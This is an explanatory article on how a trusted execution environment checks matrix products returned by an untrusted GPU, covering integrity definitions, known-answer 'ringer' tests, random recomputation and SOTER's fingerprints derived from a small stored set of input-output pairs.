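# Checking outsourced neural network computation with fingerprint inputs, and why a fixed set of fingerprints is weak

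## Why outsourced neural network computation needs checking

In outsourced neural network computation, one computer does a neural network's arithmetic for another. Most use of large models works this way, since few users own hardware that could run them. Users want to know that the results are correct, but they lack the computing power to check them by recomputing them.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale inside a single server. A protected program receives the user's input, passes the heavy multiplications to a graphics processor (GPU), and must decide whether to accept the numbers that come back. The protected program is the *verifier*, and the GPU is the *untrusted processor*, which is much faster than the verifier but may be under the control of someone hostile.

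The verifier runs in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a processor isolated by hardware. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. Intel makes two kinds of TEE. SGX protects a single program in a region called an enclave, while the newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that TDX is considerably easier to work with but requires trusting the virtual machine's entire operating system.

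In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) developed this division of labour for neural networks. It helps only if the GPU's computation and the verifier's check together take less time than running the whole network inside the TEE. Their GPU was fast enough to leave plenty of time for the check. With MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, the TEE processed 16 images a second and the GPU processed 900.

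### Where the arithmetic is

A layer of a network typically has a linear step followed by a non-linear one. An operator F is *linear* if F(ax + by) = aF(x) + bF(y) for all inputs x and y and all numbers a and b. The standard example is multiplication by a matrix of weights, and another is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. Many layers then add a constant, the bias, which makes the step no longer strictly linear, but the verifier can do this addition itself with very little computation. The most common non-linear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is not linear because ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, while ReLU(1 − 1) is 0.

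The linear steps take far more computation than the non-linear ones. In a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels, every number in the output takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiplications, and ReLU then needs one comparison. Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image network from 2014, on a single CPU thread. In *SOTER*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) put convolution alone at 93.5% of the computation in the slightly deeper VGG19. The two percentages need not add up to 100, because the networks differ and VGG19 also has fully connected layers, which are linear too. A verifier can therefore outsource nearly all the computation by handing out the linear steps and running only the non-linear ones itself.

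Those figures don't apply to language models. The Transformers behind them compare every token of a prompt with the tokens before it, producing scores that a non-linear function called softmax turns into weights. The table of scores grows with the square of the prompt's length, and for a prompt of 6,000 tokens it has 36 million entries per attention head. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, tried the old division of labour between TEE and GPU on the attention layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As prompts grew longer, softmax inside the TEE and traffic between the TEE and GPU became major parts of the delay. The other large components of a Transformer are still mostly matrix multiplication, so the old division suits them.

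### Why not run the whole network in the TEE

Early enclaves had little memory. Intel noted in 2022 that most SGX platforms reserved 128 or 256 MB for protected data, and an enclave could use 96 MB of the 128. The neural network VGG16 takes up about 550 MB, so an enclave running it had to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of ordinary memory, which slowed it badly.

That limit no longer applies. Since the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors, Intel has offered up to 512 GB of enclave memory per socket, or 1 TB on a two-socket machine, though some models offer much less. The newer design encrypts memory without the on-chip tree of hashes that capped enclave memory in the older one. Virtual-machine TEEs such as TDX can also protect up to terabytes of memory.

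The TEE is slow mainly because it runs on a CPU. Chen and colleagues give about 1.2 trillion arithmetic operations per second for a modern server CPU and over 145 trillion for an NVIDIA H20 GPU, roughly 120 times as many. The protection itself slows the work much less. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 language models inside SGX and TDX and lost under 10% of throughput compared with the same processor without protection, though the loss with TDX rose to between 12 and 24% when the work spanned two sockets.

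In practice the gap is often smaller, because some workloads are limited by memory bandwidth, and the H20 moves data only about eight times as fast as the CPU. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) reports a GPU running about nine times as fast as TDX on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For small batches of short requests, Chrapek and colleagues found a CPU TEE cheaper per token than a GPU with a TEE. So outsourcing isn't always worthwhile, and it is most attractive for big batches and long inputs, where the arithmetic is heavy.

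### What integrity means

A verifier of this kind has *integrity* if it accepts a wrong result only with a small, stated probability. Tramèr and Boneh define this formally for a network F, an input x and a small number t. A scheme has t-integrity if, for every x and every strategy the untrusted processor has the computing power to carry out, the probability that the verifier outputs something other than F(x) without rejecting is less than t. Rejection doesn't count against integrity, so a scheme can have t-integrity even if a GPU returns only wrong results and the user gets no answers.

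The *soundness error* of a check is the highest probability, over the verifier's random choices, that it accepts a wrong result. The definition assumes the GPU uses the strategy most likely to get a wrong result accepted, so it requires no estimate of how likely the GPU is to misbehave. A check is *complete* if it accepts correct results, a property Tramèr and Boneh call correctness. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier can reject everything to get a soundness error of zero or accept everything to be complete.

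If a check accepts a wrong result with probability at most ε (its soundness error), then k independent repetitions all accept it with probability at most ε^k. In a network with n outsourced layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result in at least one layer is at most nε. With ε = 2^−40 and 50 layers, that is about 1 in 22 billion. The bound ε^k assumes independence, so the probabilities can't be multiplied if the untrusted processor learns something in one round that helps it pass the next.

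Completeness is hard to achieve because machines that run the same computation honestly can get different results. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked its most likely next token. A check on floating-point results therefore has to allow some tolerance, and it can't rule out errors within that tolerance. The alternative is to convert weights and inputs to integers, on which arithmetic is exact. Tramèr and Boneh did this, losing at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

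*Confidentiality*, a separate property, means that whoever controls the GPU cannot read the weights or the user's inputs. A GPU can return correct products while its owner copies everything that passes through it. Hiding the data doesn't ensure that the results are correct either. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read, but Chrapek and colleagues note that it offers no integrity protection.

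People also confuse integrity with *attestation*, in which a TEE produces a signed statement of which code it is running. A remote user can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key to confirm that the TEE is running the expected verifier. The GPU sits outside the TEE, so the signature doesn't cover it, and the verifier still has to check the GPU's results another way. Customers of a cloud service also can't turn on a TEE or verify its attestation unless the provider lets them, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services*.

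Zhou and colleagues also define a broader property, *service integrity*, which requires both the model the customer gets and the bill to match the contract. A check on matrix products covers only part of this, because it can catch a wrong multiplication but can't show whether the provider counted the tokens honestly.

### Whom the user trusts, and why results might be wrong

Chen and colleagues state the usual assumptions, which are that the TEE hardware and the attested code inside it work as intended, and that the verifier's random numbers stay secret. The GPU and all its software are untrusted. In a scheme that aims only for integrity, whoever controls the GPU sees the weights of the outsourced layers, every input to them, and the whole history of requests. They can change any reply, and may choose to change only a few.

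Chen and colleagues set aside denial of service and side channels, which are traces such as timing or memory-access patterns that leak from a TEE. Tramèr and Boneh thought side channels a minor concern here because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. Their argument is reasonable for the user's data but weaker for the check because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a leak can undermine integrity if it exposes the secrets used for verification.

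The obvious reason for a provider to return a wrong result is to save money. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that serves a cheaper model than the one the client paid for, or skips the model and returns a cached answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) raises the possibility that a provider might also lower the numerical precision without telling the client.

There is some evidence that customers don't always get what they pay for. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers of Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs whose distribution differed from that of Meta's reference weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers who claim to offer well-known models without regional restrictions. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. On a benchmark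 of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The audit doesn't establish what the operators intended, and differences in score alone don't prove that they swapped the model.

Sabotage and manipulation are further motives, though the examples in the literature are mostly hypothetical. Shen and colleagues imagine a competitor who spoils a model's answers to ruin its maker's reputation, and an attacker who breaks into a self-driving system and corrupts its obstacle detector so that the car gets wrong instructions. Jin and colleagues add the case of someone altering responses to steer a client's decisions.

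Errors can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

All of this evidence concerns whole services, and none of it involves a GPU returning false products to a TEE on the same machine. It is therefore much stronger support for the general worry that wrong results can go unnoticed for a long time than for any estimate of how often this particular failure occurs.

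The cause of an error matters to the design of a check. A faulty GPU makes errors whether or not it is being checked, so almost any regular spot check will eventually find a frequent fault. An *adaptive adversary*, however, chooses each reply based on everything it has seen so far. Integrity, as Tramèr and Boneh define it, has to hold against both.

### What "fingerprint" means

The word "fingerprint" has at least four meanings in work on neural networks, and readers can easily mistakenly apply a result about one to another.

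In research on model ownership, a fingerprint is a mark that identifies a model. *IPGuard* (2021) takes a trained classifier and finds data points close to the boundary between its classes. The owner can use those points to recognise a pirated copy, even a modified one. A watermark serves a similar purpose, but the owner has to embed it during training or fine-tuning.

Auditors of online services use "fingerprint" to mean a statistical profile of a model's answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds such a profile by asking a trusted copy of the model a set of probe questions many times. The auditor then asks the service the same questions and accepts its claim about which model it runs if the two sets of answers have similar enough distributions. The identity tests on shadow APIs were of this general type.

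Karvonen and colleagues use "fingerprint" to mean a compressed record of a network's internal values. The provider multiplies a long vector of those values by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, called a *random projection*, and sends it with the output. A verifier with its own trusted copy of the model recomputes the values and checks them against the fingerprint.

Shen and colleagues use *fingerprint* in yet another sense, the one that applies to a verifier checking the GPU beside it. Their fingerprint is an input whose correct output the verifier has already computed inside the TEE. The verifier sends this input to the GPU along with the real work and compares the result with the stored answer. With integer arithmetic, a mismatch proves that the result was wrong. A match shows only that the GPU handled that one input correctly, and the verifier must infer that it handled the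 real inputs the same way.

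## Hiding questions with known answers among real work

Testing a machine with questions the tester has already answered is an idea from volunteer computing, in which a project splits a huge calculation into small tasks for strangers' home computers. The best-known example, SETI@home, searched radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence and had over 4.5 million users. Anyone could join, and some volunteers cheated. Zhao and Lo, in *Result Verification and Trust-based Scheduling in Open Peer-to-Peer Cycle Sharing Systems*, mention some who faked the number of tasks they had finished in order to climb a public ranking. Unofficial patches also circulated that made the software faster but gave wrong results.

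Ordinary error detection doesn't help much here. Sarmenta (2001) pointed out in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* that a checksum guards against random faults, but a saboteur who takes the program apart can work out a valid checksum for a bad result. The usual alternative was voting, in which several computers do the same task and the project accepts the answer most of them give. Voting at least doubles the work, and it fails when the wrong answers agree. This can happen without a conspiracy, because everyone running the same bad patch makes the same mistakes.

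### Ringers

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) describes a method that takes much less computation but works for only one kind of task. Suppose a project has a message and its encrypted version, and wants to find the key. It divides the possible keys among thousands of workers. Only one worker's share contains the right key, so almost every honest worker reports that it found nothing. A worker who does no work can send the same report and will almost certainly be right.

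The supervisor, meaning the project's own trusted server, can prevent this as follows:

1. It picks a few keys at random from the worker's share and encrypts the message with each of them. The resulting ciphertexts are the *ringers*.
2. It mixes the ringers with the ciphertext it actually wants to break and sends the worker the whole list.
3. The worker tries every key in its share and returns each one that produces a ciphertext on the list.
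4. The supervisor pays only if all the keys it picked come back.

The worker can't tell which ciphertext is the real target. It has to search for the planted keys, because the encryption is a one-way function, easy to compute and hard to reverse. If it searches only half of its share, it has an even chance of finding each ringer, so with five ringers it finds them all 1 time in 32. The supervisor should vary the number of ringers, since a worker that knew there were five could stop searching after finding the fifth.

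This method depends on the supervisor being able to produce known answers with little computation. In the key search, each one takes a single encryption. If the worker has only the ciphertext and must look for any key that gives plausible text, the supervisor has to find such keys itself to plant them. According to Szajda, Lawson and Owen (2003), in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations*, that can take more computation than giving every task to two workers.

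Szajda and colleagues extended ringers to problems without a one-way function by getting the known answers from the workers themselves. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The supervisor first gives a small fraction of the tasks to two workers each and compares their results. It keeps the best routes and hides them as ringers among the remaining tasks. Szajda and colleagues calculated that if the first batch contains only 2% of the tasks, it is virtually certain to include at least 100 of the best 10,000 results. The supervisor thus gets 100 ringers for about 2% extra computation, compared with 100% for duplicating every task. The disadvantage is that tasks go out in two waves, which at least doubles the time a single job takes.

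For simulations that run on random numbers, the supervisor runs one random seed itself and sends it to the workers among other seeds.

Szajda and colleagues also list the properties that good ringers need, two of which conflict. Workers must be unable to distinguish ringers from other data, however many tasks they complete, but the same ringers should ideally serve many tasks, to spread out the work of computing them. They argue that a supervisor can have both, because even a modest number of ringers can be combined in many ways. They give no probability for this, and they warn that a participant who recognises the ringers can get around the whole scheme.

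### How likely a set of tests is to catch errors

If a machine answers each test wrongly with probability q, independently of the other tests, it passes any one test with probability 1 − q and all k tests with probability (1 − q)^k.

| Error rate on tests (q) | Passes 10 tests | Passes 50 tests | Passes 100 tests | Tests needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 299 |
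| 5% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5 |

For small q, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/q tests. A few tests are therefore enough to catch a machine that is often wrong, but catching rare errors takes many.

Zhao and Lo used the same formula to analyse a scheme they called Quiz, which mixes known-answer tasks into each package of real ones and discards the package if any quiz answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of the computers are malicious and each of those returns a wrong answer half the time. Without quizzes, 15% of all results are wrong. With four quizzes per package, about 1.3% of accepted results are wrong, according to their formula. If the malicious computers return a wrong answer only a tenth of the time, four quizzes reduce the share of wrong results from 3% to about 2.2%.

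A single wrong result is harder still to catch. If a verifier hides 10 tests among 100 real inputs and the machine gets exactly one of the 110 wrong, chosen at random, the error falls on a test only 9% of the time. Even if half of all inputs were tests, the verifier would miss the error half the time. Planted tests alone therefore fall far short of a soundness error like 2^−40 for each result.

The formula also requires that the worker cannot recognise a test, cannot predict when one will come, and behaves the same way on tests as on real work. The verifier relies most directly on the third condition, because q is the error rate on tests and the verifier wants to know the error rate on everything else. If the worker is hostile, the first two conditions are the reason to believe the third. A broken machine can violate the third by accident, for example if a fault affects only very large numbers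 and all the tests use small ones.

Some recent designs for running language models on many independently owned machines try to enforce these conditions. *PlanetServe* (2025) describes an anonymous network that carries both users' requests and test requests, so a machine can't tell who sent a request. The test prompts still have to look like ordinary prompts. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the system chooses which results to audit only after the machines have committed to them, so the machines can't predict which ones will be checked. A verifier can also try to hide the content of a test by masking or encrypting it.

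### The examiner who reuses her questions

Suppose an examiner has a large pile of arithmetic problems and pays a student to solve 100 of them every week. She has solved ten other problems herself, and she hides the same ten in every week's sheet.

The first student she hires is careless and gets one problem in ten wrong, at random, so the formula describes him well. He has a 35% chance of getting all ten hidden problems right in a given week, and about a 0.5% chance of doing so five weeks in a row. Reusing the hidden problems does no harm, because he is as likely to get an old problem wrong as a new one.

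The next student makes no random mistakes but believes that 7 × 8 is 54. The examiner finds this out in the first week if one of the ten problems involves 7 × 8; otherwise, repeating the same ten will never reveal it. His fault doesn't change over time either, but his answers to a repeated question aren't independent, so the formula works only if she keeps drawing new questions.

A third student keeps her old sheets and notices that the same ten problems keep coming back. She can then solve those ten carefully and write anything for the rest. Her error rate on the tests is zero, so she passes with probability (1 − 0)^k = 1 for any number of tests k. More weeks of testing make the examiner more confident, but they also help the student identify the test problems.

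The third student is an adaptive adversary. The algebra still holds for her, but q is no longer related to the real work. The same record of passed tests is therefore good evidence about a machine with random faults, but very poor evidence about one whose controller can learn from the past.

The examiner could write new questions every week, but she would have to solve them herself. She could also wait until the student hands in the sheet, then pick a few of the real problems at random and solve those.

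### Redoing a random part of the work

The second option is *random recomputation*, in which the verifier redoes a secretly chosen part of the real work and compares results. The worker has no special questions to recognise, so the main thing to protect is the choice of what to check. Usually the worker must commit to its results by sending a short cryptographic digest of them before it learns which ones the verifier wants to see.

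Sarmenta called this spot-checking. Checking 10% of the work slows a project down by a factor of about 1.11, while voting slows it down by a factor of at least 2. When the server catches a worker, it throws away everything that worker has submitted. A saboteur who corrupts more results gets caught sooner, which limits the damage. If caught workers can't rejoin, Sarmenta's bound caps the average share of accepted results that are wrong, whatever fixed error rate the saboteurs choose. The cap is about 0.8% when a tenth of the workers are saboteurs, each worker does 50 tasks and the server checks 10% of results.

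The checked fraction can be tiny. In a 2005 poster from Purdue University, Murugesan applied the method to a program that computes how molecules fit together, and sampled 1,000 of about 100 million energy calculations. With that sample, a worker who had faked 1% of the calculations would escape detection about once in 23,000 times, but a worker who had faked only one would be caught just once in 100,000 times.

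In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the detection formula on neural network training. They faked part of each training run and had a verifier redo ten randomly chosen segments. The formula predicts that at most 35% of runs pass when a tenth of the run is fake, and 3% when three tenths are. The measured pass rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. The 49% came from one type of network, on which 22 of 45 partly faked runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten segments contained faked work, mostly through bad luck. In the remaining run, the verifier picked a partly faked segment, but its error was within the tolerance for rounding.

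Nguyen and colleagues stress that the formula holds only if the trainer must commit to the whole run before it can see which segments the verifier will check. Their forger followed one fixed strategy, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about an adaptive adversary. The check would find a single bad segment between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

### GOAT and GINN

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) used random recomputation in a system that pairs a TEE with an untrusted GPU. *GINN* (2022) is their fuller version. Both systems protect training, in which a network's weights change a little at every step.

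At each step, the TEE picks the batch of training data and gives the GPU the seeds for any random choices, so that the TEE can reproduce the step later. The GPU computes the gradients, which determine how each weight should change, and returns them. The TEE updates the weights, stores an authenticated snapshot and decides at random whether to check the step. To check a step, it recomputes the gradients from the previous snapshot while the GPU continues with later steps. If the results differ, the TEE does not sign the finished model.

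In ordinary training, a single huge gradient can overwrite the model, so checking only a small share of the steps would be useless without a limit on gradient size. The TEE therefore *clips* every gradient, forcing it into a narrow range. An attacker then has to corrupt many steps to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input sets off. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took at least 181 corrupted steps. Very tight clipping raised the number considerably but also reduced the accuracy of honest training from about 72% to 61%.

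Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report a detection probability of 0.999 and training 2 to 20 times faster than inside the TEE alone. That probability depends on how many steps are bad. If 70 steps in a million are bad, the TEE has to check about 10% of all steps to reach 0.999. At that rate, it would catch a single bad step only 10% of the time.

The GPU also runs well below its full speed, even with the speed-up. On the image network ResNet34, the GPU trained on about 60 images a second and the TEE on about 1.5. Using a quick randomised test for the matrix products, the TEE could still check only about 3% of the steps without slowing the GPU.

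Newer hardware and a looser goal reduce the overhead a lot. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to certify differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single person's data affects the model much. For fine-tuning language models, the checks add 4.4% to 14.9% to the time of ordinary private training on a GPU, whereas training inside the TEE takes 8 to 9.2 times as long. If the TEE checks each step with probability p, it catches at least one of M bad steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 bad steps, it has to check about 5.8% of all steps.

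Ge and colleagues accept that their checks may miss tampering when fewer than 50 steps are bad, because the tampering they tried at that level barely improved the model and leaked no measurable extra information. They don't claim this for every kind of tampering, and under their worst-case bound the privacy loss could grow several hundredfold. To limit how much GPU tampering can go undetected within the rounding tolerance, the TEE adds up the differences it measures on checked steps and stops training if the total gets too large.

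### What a planted test saves

A planted test with a new question saves the verifier no work compared with recomputation, because the verifier has to compute the right answer either way. The planted test also uses GPU time on an input nobody needed. It is weaker evidence than recomputation, which checks a result that the user will receive.

Planted tests save time and computation only because the verifier can prepare the answers beforehand. Doing so shortens the wait for each reply, and reusing each answer many times also reduces the total work. In the GINN experiments, the TEE needed about a quarter of a second to run one image through ResNet34. If each answer is used 1,000 times, that comes to about a quarter of a millisecond per test.

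Hiding questions with known answers works for a finished model, because its weights stay fixed and an answer computed once remains correct for as long as the model is in service. It doesn't work for training, where the weights keep changing and a stored answer soon becomes wrong. Shen and colleagues' SOTER takes advantage of the fixed weights by deriving its tests from a small stored set of known answers.

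## How new fingerprints are derived from a stored set

Shen and colleagues built SOTER for networks that run on a customer's own device, such as a car or a home monitor. The company that made the network sends it encrypted, and only the device's TEE can decrypt it. The verifier therefore checks results on the company's behalf, while the device's owner or an intruder may control the GPU. SOTER has to both keep the weights secret from whoever controls the GPU and catch wrong results.

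To catch them, Shen and colleagues wanted to use inputs with known answers, but they faced what they call a dilemma between timeliness and obliviousness. *Obliviousness* means that the untrusted processor can't tell the tests from the real inputs. A fixed list of tests is quick to use but recognisable. New tests avoid this, but the TEE has to compute their answers, and it runs linear operators up to 30 times slower than the GPU. The TEE would have to either delay every request or test only occasionally, in which case a car might act on a wrong result before the next test.

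The TEE could instead prepare a stock of single-use tests while the device is idle, but it would still have to do all the slow arithmetic and store the results. With 32-bit numbers, one test for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes up about 33 kB, so a thousand take up 33 MB. The large enclaves of recent server processors don't help here, because most of the newer TEE designs don't support phones and laptops, according to *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues), a method for hiding a language model's weights, gives 128 MB as the typical limit for TEEs on such devices.

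SOTER stores only ten tests per operator and makes all the others from them.

### The scheme step by step

Before the device answers any requests, the TEE prepares the network:

1. It goes through the operators that it is able to outsource and picks about 80% of them at random.
2. It multiplies all the weights of each chosen operator by a secret random number and copies the result to the GPU. The GPU's outputs will then be too large or too small by that factor, which the TEE can divide out.
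3. For each chosen operator, it generates ten random inputs and computes the correct outputs itself. These ten input-output pairs are the *cornerstone fingerprints*.

It then does the following each time it passes data to the GPU:

4. It picks some of the operator's cornerstones at random and draws a random coefficient for each. It multiplies each cornerstone's input by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a new test input.
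5. It combines the stored outputs in the same way, with the same coefficients, to get the expected answer.
6. It sends the test to the GPU along with the real data and compares the answer that comes back with the expected one.
7. If the two differ, it aborts the run. It can then prepare the network again from the beginning, with new secret factors.

In step 5, the TEE gets the operator's output for the new input without running the slow operator on it. Because the operator is linear, its output for c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … is c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …, where y₁, y₂, … are the stored outputs. Szajda and colleagues had argued that a modest number of ringers can be combined in many ways, and linearity lets the TEE combine them with very little computation. Because the coefficients are random, the TEE practically never sends the same test twice, though every test is a combination of the same ten inputs.

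Step 2 protects only the weights. Mao and colleagues report that later research found serious flaws in this and similar ways of hiding them. The check uses the same arithmetic with or without the secret factors, as long as the stored outputs are scaled to match.

SOTER tests the GPU on every request rather than on a random selection of requests. It runs one test each time the work moves from the TEE to the GPU. VGG19 has 41 operators that SOTER could outsource. If a random fifth of them stay in the TEE, the work moves to the GPU about seven times per request, so SOTER runs about seven tests.

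### Why the first two operators stay in the TEE

If the GPU ran the network's first operator, the GPU's input would be the customer's own image or text. A hostile customer would know that input and could tell it apart from a test. SOTER avoids this by always running the first two operators inside the TEE, even if it could outsource them. The GPU then receives only intermediate values, which the customer can't work out without the weights of those two operators. SOTER never copies those weights to the GPU, even in scaled form.

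An operator is smaller than what people usually call a layer. The first two operators in VGG19 are a convolution and the ReLU that follows it. That convolution accounts for under half a percent of the network's multiplications, so keeping it in the TEE slows the computation only slightly.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator multiplies an input of three numbers by a matrix W with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). The operator multiplies each row by the corresponding input number and adds the results.

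The TEE has stored two cornerstones:

- The input (1, 0, 1) gives the first row plus the third, which is (6, 8).
- The input (0, 1, 1) gives the second row plus the third, which is (8, 10).

It now draws the coefficients 2 and 3. The new test input is

2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5),

and the expected answer is

2 × (6, 8) + 3 × (8, 10) = (36, 46).

Multiplying (2, 3, 5) by W directly gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 36 and 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 = 46, so the shortcut gives the right output here.

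If someone had changed the last weight on the GPU from 6 to 7, the GPU would return (36, 51). The second number would be 5 too high because the GPU would multiply the third input, 5, by a weight that is 1 too large. The TEE would detect the difference and abort.

### How much arithmetic the shortcut saves

In this small example the shortcut saves nothing. The direct multiplication takes 6 multiplications, while combining two pairs of five numbers each takes 10.

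Combining stored pairs saves more computation as the layer gets larger. For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, computing a new answer directly takes m × n multiplications, while combining T stored pairs takes T × (m + n), including those needed to make the test input. With ten pairs, the two methods take the same number of multiplications for a layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the direct method takes about 16.8 million multiplications and combining all ten pairs takes about 82,000, roughly 205 times fewer. This ratio doesn't depend on prompt length, since both counts grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

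For a convolution, the reduction in work grows with the number of channels. With 3×3 weights and 64 channels in and out, computing each output number directly takes 576 multiplications. Combining ten stored pairs takes 20, ten for the output number and ten for the matching part of the input, which reduces the multiplications by a factor of about 29. With 512 channels, the factor is about 230.

But a stored pair for a convolution can be very large, because its size depends on the data rather than the weights. The second convolution in VGG19 takes in and returns 64 channels of 224 × 224 numbers. At 32 bits per number, ten pairs take up about 257 MB, while the weights take up only about 0.15 MB. The pairs alone need about twice the 128 MB that Xiong and colleagues give for a whole TEE. SOTER can move encrypted pages to ordinary memory when the enclave is full, but this takes time, so there is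 a strong practical reason to keep the stored set small.

Xiong and colleagues save memory in a similar way when they hide a language model's weights with masks. The masks would take up several gigabytes if the TEE stored them in full, so they generate the masks for all layers from a few reused "cornerstone" factors, which need only megabytes. These factors only hide weights and are not used to check results.

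### Where the rule holds

Shen and colleagues say the rule behind step 5 follows from a weaker property, which they call associativity. An operator has this property if scaling its input scales its output by the same factor. ReLU has it for positive factors, and so does max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of an image. They therefore count both among the operators they can outsource.

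Preserving scaling isn't enough for step 5, though, because the operator must also preserve sums. ReLU doesn't. If the TEE derived a test for ReLU by adding the inputs 1 and −1 from the earlier example, it would expect 1, but an honest GPU would return 0 and fail. Of the 41 operators that SOTER can outsource in VGG19, only 18 are linear and so meet both requirements. In the Transformer from the same experiments, 311 of 360 are linear.

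SOTER's GPU often runs several operators in a row before returning a result, and the sequence can include a ReLU. The rule then fails for the sequence as a whole, even if it holds for each convolution in it. Shen and colleagues describe the test for one operator at a time and report no false alarms, so their software presumably applies the rule only to operators for which it is valid. It is simpler to outsource only linear operators, as Tramèr and Boneh did.

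A bias causes a similar problem. Suppose the operator in the example also adds (1, 1) to every output. The stored answers become (7, 9) and (9, 11), and combining them with the coefficients 2 and 3 gives (41, 51). The correct answer to (2, 3, 5) is (37, 47), because the bias should be counted once and the combination counts it five times. The verifier can avoid this by adding the bias itself, or by choosing coefficients that add up to 1.

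Rounding makes even a linear operator slightly inexact. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and an operator multiplies its input by 0.33. For the stored input 0.8 it gets 0.264, which it rounds to 0.26. With a coefficient of 3, the new input is 2.4 and the expected output is 3 × 0.26, or 0.78. The GPU gets 0.792 and returns 0.79, which differs from the expected output even though the GPU did the computation correctly. Real machines keep many more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but large coefficients magnify the errors in the stored outputs. A verifier that uses floating-point numbers must therefore count a difference as a mismatch only if it is too large to be explained by rounding.

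### What the check costs in practice

Shen and colleagues measured the time per request in milliseconds for six models, averaged over 10,000 inputs processed one at a time. They used an Intel E3-1280 v6 processor with SGX and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. MLP is a small fully connected network, and the next four models classify images.

| Model | Work in TEE | Work on GPU | Transfers | Check | Total | Check as share of total |
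|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 11% |
| AlexNet | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 | 12% |
| VGG19 | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 | 10% |
| ResNet152 | 92.18 | 33.97 | 25.98 | 14.75 | 153.88 | 10% |
| DenseNet121 | 41.65 | 13.71 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 62.97 | 10% |
| Transformer | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 | 10% |

The component times for ResNet152 and DenseNet121 add up to 13 and 4 milliseconds more than the published totals, so their shares are approximate. Still, checking takes about a tenth of the total time for every model.

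The check's overhead looks larger relative to the GPU's own work. It takes about a third as long as the real computation for VGG19, and more than half as long for the MLP. This is partly because a test is as large as a real input, so a GPU processing one input at a time has to run each tested operator twice. Sending one test with a batch of eight real inputs would greatly reduce the overhead per input, but the verifier would be less likely to catch a single wrong result in the batch.

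More than half of the total time goes to the work that stays in the TEE, which limits how much a faster check could speed up the whole system. With the check included, SOTER was 1.21 to 4.29 times faster than MLCapsule, which runs the entire network in the TEE. It was 1.03 to 1.27 times slower than AegisDNN, which also uses the GPU but leaves some of the weights exposed and doesn't check results. The check accounts for only part of that difference. On the Transformer, for instance, SOTER was about 127 milliseconds slower than AegisDNN, and its check took 74 milliseconds.

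Deeper networks also require more hand-overs, and SOTER needs a new test for each. Mao and colleagues reduced the hand-overs to two per request, whatever the size of the network, by transforming the whole model so that the GPU can run it without interruption. However, their system is designed only to keep the weights secret.

### The same check in TSQP

Sun, Xiong and colleagues presented a related system, TSQP, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It is for *quantised* networks, which store weights as small integers to save memory and time. Each group of weights has a *scale*, and multiplying the integers by the scale gives back the original values. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the weights 0.5 and −0.3 become 25 and −15.

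*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of defences for AI models on phones and similar devices, explains that TSQP keeps certain scales inside the TEE. Whoever controls the rest of the device sees only integers, which makes the model harder to steal. TSQP also changes the integer weights to make them less similar to the originals. According to the review, TSQP protects the integrity of results too and handles integer overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the 8 bits meant to hold it.

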